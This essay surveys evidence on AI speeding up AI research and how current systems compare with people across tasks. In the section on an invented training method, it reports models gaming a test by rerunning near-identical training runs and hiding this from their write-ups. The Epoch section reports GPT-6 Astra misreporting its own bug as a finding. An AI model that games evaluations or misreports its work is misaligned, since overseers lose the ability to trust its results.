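Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power as well. He uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Doubling progress would take 3.5 times as much labour if labour alone increased, but only twice as much if compute doubled too. In the second case, labour would account for 55% of the doubling. AI's share would be 55% of METR's 80%, or about 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half. But the extra compute would have been much less useful without AI to think of experiments and write the code for them, so AI's share depends partly on how credit is assigned.

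Another objection is that AI assistance may explain much less of Anthropic's acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding assistants with that speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so their acceleration could be the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning, a year later.

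This is partly compatible with METR's account, since METR thought that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 and AI assistance more since then. From here, a one-off gain should leave Anthropic's progress fast but steady, whereas growing help from AI should keep speeding it up unless something else holds it back. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI performs and how companies divide their computing power. Publishing these figures regularly would also help to test Tadepalli's objection.

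Better models could do more research, which would lead to still better models. Genewein and colleagues explain that such growth can be faster than exponential. If the first doubling of capability took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into two years. No real process does that, and they say nobody knows when obstacles would slow this one. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's finding as evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large speed-up. He still thinks it plausible that the shortage will have an effect later.

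In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say they now expect that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. For now, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, AI agents write code, run experiments and test some ideas of their own, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### An invention the models missed

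Speeding up researchers is easier than replacing them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which models had to carry out a whole research project alone. They had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that paper's method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model in the test had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

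GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting known techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Newer models whose training data probably included the paper did better, but still didn't match the human method. The models were evidently weak at implementing good ideas as well as at generating them.

Both original models also repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average. The models barely mentioned the repeats in their write-ups, or left them out, so a person had to check everything. The same trick would work on AlphaEvolve if its test were noisy.

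This was a single, hard task. The human method was good enough to publish, and many researchers given the same assignment would also fail to match it. The result is also compatible with METR's, because a model that writes code quickly and runs experiments well can greatly speed up a team whose members supply the judgement, even if it accomplishes little on its own.

### Undirected, or just automated?

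Evolution shows that a process whose basic step is blind can produce general ability in people, and nothing in how networks learn to plan suggests that machines are different. But nobody has yet fixed a simple set of rules, left it to run without further human choices, and got a generally capable machine. AlphaZero comes fairly close for board games, though its designers gave it the rules and a search procedure. Today's broadly capable models depend on text written by people, targets that people chose, and thousands of corrections along the way.

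Developers have spent years replacing targets that didn't work, which seriously weakens the claim that optimising for any target could produce such systems. It weakens the claim about present methods less, because those methods already include developers' steering. But people may no longer be able to steer once a system's work is better than they can judge. That hardly matters on tasks with a reliable automatic test, but on other tasks developers would need some replacement for their own judgement.

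AI systems might supply it, and companies are already moving towards this. But a laboratory that ran without people would still not be a blind process, because models that can predict the results of an experiment would be choosing which ones to run. The direction would come from whatever those models had learned to pursue.

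## How today's systems compare with people, task by task

How much of the optimisation people can leave AI systems to direct depends on which jobs those systems already do as well as people. As of late 2026, the leading systems outperform experts at many problems with a definite answer, but competent employees still do much ordinary office work better. Comparisons also depend on which people were tested, since a system that outperforms volunteers may still do worse than specialists.

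### Problems with a definite answer

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 calculations from theoretical physics research whose answers had not been published. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. The graders at first marked several of those answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' original solutions, which therefore contained more errors than the model's answers.

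However, a physicist had already found 50 questions precise enough to have a single answer, and finding such questions is a large part of research.

Diagnosis also has a right answer, but a doctor has to gather the evidence first. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a *Science* study in which Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians each had to ask questions and order tests to diagnose simulated cases.

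| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

On the very hard cases, the physicians had reference materials but no specialist to consult. A hospital would normally call one in, so the physicians' 36% is probably well below what the medical profession as a whole could manage. The emergency cases are fairer to generalists, and the system still led by 33 points. But simulations don't require anyone to examine a patient, notice that they are hiding something, or persuade them to have a test.

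### Tasks that take days

In software, the best-known comparison with people is METR's measure mentioned earlier, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a 2025 paper from METR, named it the "50% time horizon". METR pays skilled people to do each task, averages the times of those who succeed, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve of the form

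p = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs and h is the 50% horizon. The exponent k sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours; agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of completing a two-hour task is about even on average, but it varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it completed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

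Horizons have grown faster than some well-informed people expected. In January 2026 the longest was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already looked much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

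The lengths themselves are uncertain. METR had so few long tasks in March that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November Kinniment and colleagues added much longer ones, but mostly had to estimate how long people would take. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a consistent error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, because an error that affects all models alike doesn't change how fast they improve. He could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would distort the trend as well.

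METR's November update also tested models on designing new evaluations, which is work that a computer cannot mark. METR's researchers judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had made some progress, though. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

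### A week or sixteen minutes?

Success rates are much less impressive on the real research tasks that OpenAI's staff give its agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

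OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post with the same main title, had announced that the company now had an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two posts are compatible if "can" means "sometimes does". A system that failed at more than half of the tasks meant to take an afternoon would still need a lot of checking.

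Ramez Naam, an author and investor, thinks such figures discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) estimates the length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time inside two companies. Faisal gives the results as about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the same models' benchmark scores are roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times longer. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, overshoots by a factor of more than 100. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

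METR found that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic. Cotra argues that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Part of the contrast between a week and sixteen minutes arises because the week is a 50% horizon and the sixteen minutes is an 80% horizon. If success falls with task length along a curve like METR's, completing 46% of tasks that take two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours at OpenAI. But the difference in success rates doesn't explain Naam's ratios, which compare one 80% horizon with another.

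The human times also measure different things. METR's testers start each task knowing little about it, like new hires, whereas an OpenAI researcher knows the project. In the 2025 paper that introduced time horizons, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the project, a difference of that size could account for much of a 33-fold gap. The full gap would still matter to an employer, who would compare the agent with staff who also know the project.

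METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. Colleagues ask for things that are vague or turn out to be impossible, and such requests shorten an 80% horizon by a surprising amount. For example, a model might have a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours. If 15% of requests were impossible, whatever their length, the model would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. On the same curve, it could do that only for tasks of up to 24 minutes. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was.

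If these differences stay the same size, none of them explains why the gap should grow. Researchers may be giving the agents harder work as they come to trust them, which OpenAI's September post supports. OpenAI's figures also fit a fast trend at lower success rates. Using the curve from the last example, a rise from 23% to 46% success on tasks of the same length means that the 50% horizon grew about 3.4-fold in seven months. It therefore doubled every four months, which is close to METR's rate. Naam's slower trend is for 80% success between June and October. Both trends could be right if models are quickly learning to do longer tasks but still fail at much the same share of short ones.

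METR's chart is therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving on clear tasks than of how much of a job an employer could hand over to it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes engineers and businesspeople sharing the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. But METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

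### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI tests models on jobs its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. People mark the results by hand against the standard they expect from a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 raised the best average to 82% in November, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%. None of the six models tested met the staff standard on any task.

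Work that meets 65% of the requirements may be worth much less than 65% of the finished job. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, so a reader who trusted the report would have been worse off than without it.

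In November the models also tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that models may not be able to take over the judging soon as well.

No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch maintains the test. Once Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, Epoch dropped that task from the evaluation and partly automated the work. If a test keeps dropping the tasks that AI masters, AI will always seem to fail every task in it. Two Claude models also matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, though they did worse than Epoch's staff.

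Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" in his post *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. "Jagged" means very good at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Mollick asked the model to hack some hardware, start a profitable business and do original academic research, among other tasks. Mowshowitz recommends the model for long and difficult tasks but finds it no better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday tasks. A person who could do original research would rarely need help with a clean, simple graphic, so people's sense of which tasks are easy is a poor guide to what a model can do.

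### Physical work and work with people

Language models are becoming useful for controlling robots. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported in July that an Anthropic model had completed robot tasks on its own 20 times faster than the previous human record. In Project Fetch, an Anthropic experiment from 2025, staff with no background in robotics had to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude took about half as long as the team that couldn't, and much of its advantage came from connecting to the robot and its sensors. Language models are already good at writing software to control a machine, but that is a different skill from the one a plumber uses to loosen a rusted joint without breaking the pipe.

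Driving allows a better comparison with people doing physical work. Researchers at the self-driving car company Waymo compared its cars with human drivers in the same cities over 56.7 million miles, and reported in 2025 that the cars had about 80% fewer crashes that injured someone. The human average includes drunk and tired drivers, so the result is weaker evidence of how the cars compare with a careful professional. Driving also differs from most physical work because a car only has to steer, accelerate and brake, and much of the task is avoiding contact. A nurse lifting a patient or a cook boning a fish has to apply precise force to something soft that moves.

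In work with people, how well AI compares with a human depends heavily on what the human is asked to do. Greg Kestin and colleagues at Harvard divided 194 physics students between an AI tutor at home and a well-run active class, then swapped the groups for a second topic. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), they report that students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time. But each student had the AI tutor to themselves, while the teachers had a whole class. A human tutor working with one student might have done as well, at a far higher price. The experiment also covered only two lessons, whereas a school teacher has to keep reluctant teenagers engaged all year.

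Many jobs involve a relationship of this kind, in which a worker has to earn trust over months and the outcome depends partly on the other person. These jobs have both difficulties described earlier, long waits for results and no reliable automatic check. A short experiment can show that a system explains mechanics better than a lecturer, but comparing a system with a good teacher, social worker or sales manager takes much longer.

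### Can a machine win at everything?

On some tasks, people already do as well as possible. A perfect machine cannot beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, or add 7 and 5 more correctly than a careful adult. If "outperforming" means producing a better result, no system can outperform people at every task. A more sensible standard is that the machine is at least as good at every task and better wherever improvement is possible. It could also outperform people on some of the tied tasks by being faster or cheaper.

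Other tasks have value because a person does them. A motorbike is faster than any sprinter, but people still watch the Olympic 100 metres. If someone can't be bothered to apologise and has a machine do it, the result isn't a better apology, however well it is worded. Grace and colleagues told the researchers they surveyed to leave such cases out.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chance limits how well anyone can do in some important fields, and that people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, particularly if the trained people work in teams.

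The usual measure of forecasts shows how such a limit works. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. If an event has a true chance q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), and someone who says 60% has 0.22. No amount of skill can remove the 0.21, which is 21 times the difference between the two forecasters.

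But the size of that term depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a better-informed forecaster can tell that half of these "70%" events have a 90% chance and the other half 50%. The expected score then falls to (0.09 + 0.25)/2, or 0.17. We therefore can't tell from people's current results how much of the error is irreducible, because a system that reads more, or finds patterns people miss, may lower it.

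Experienced hurricane forecasters turned out not to be near the limit of what can be predicted. In the 2026 season up to 6 September, Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days ahead, according to Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). Storms are much easier for a system to learn to predict than politics, because they obey fixed physical laws and there are decades of detailed records of them. So the result undermines the general idea that experts are usually close to the limit, but not the specific prediction about elections and wars.

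On questions closer to that prediction, people were still ahead in October 2025 on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, where lower scores are better. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081, and the best model then tested scored 0.101. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters around late 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong only if models then took a clear lead.

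Their prediction about persuasion looks weaker. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct answers in a quiz while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus tried to talk them into particular answers. Claude was more persuasive, even when it argued for wrong answers, which reduced what people earned. Still, the human persuaders were ordinary participants, not trained negotiators or con artists. The stakes were small, and a quiz taker has little reason to distrust advice about trivia. A proper test would need professional persuaders and a decision that people care about, which would raise ethical problems.

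### What AI researchers expect

According to Sarma and colleagues, the most recent large survey of AI researchers as of early 2026 was still the one Grace and colleagues carried out in 2023. None of its 2,778 respondents had seen a reasoning model. Of the two median dates given earlier, 2047 is for when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 is for a similar question about every *occupation*.

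An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. One possible reason respondents gave a later date for occupations is that those questions also asked them to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a surgeon or a nursery teacher may find full automation harder to imagine than someone thinking about tasks in general.

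Both dates had changed a lot in the year since the previous survey, which gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. Sarma and colleagues add that different ways of asking about the same definition can shift the answer by another 10 to 15 years. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now give earlier dates, centred on the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expect AGI, by their own definitions, within one to four years. Those leaders know things that outsiders don't, but they also use such expectations to raise money.

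A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked more directly about present methods, and 76% of its 475 respondents, mostly academics, thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The panel published the results in March 2025, before AI had proved any of the famous conjectures described earlier. The answers also depend on what respondents counted as a current approach. Someone who thought that bigger pretraining runs would not be enough, but that reinforcement learning on long tasks might be, could have answered "unlikely" then and still believe they were right.
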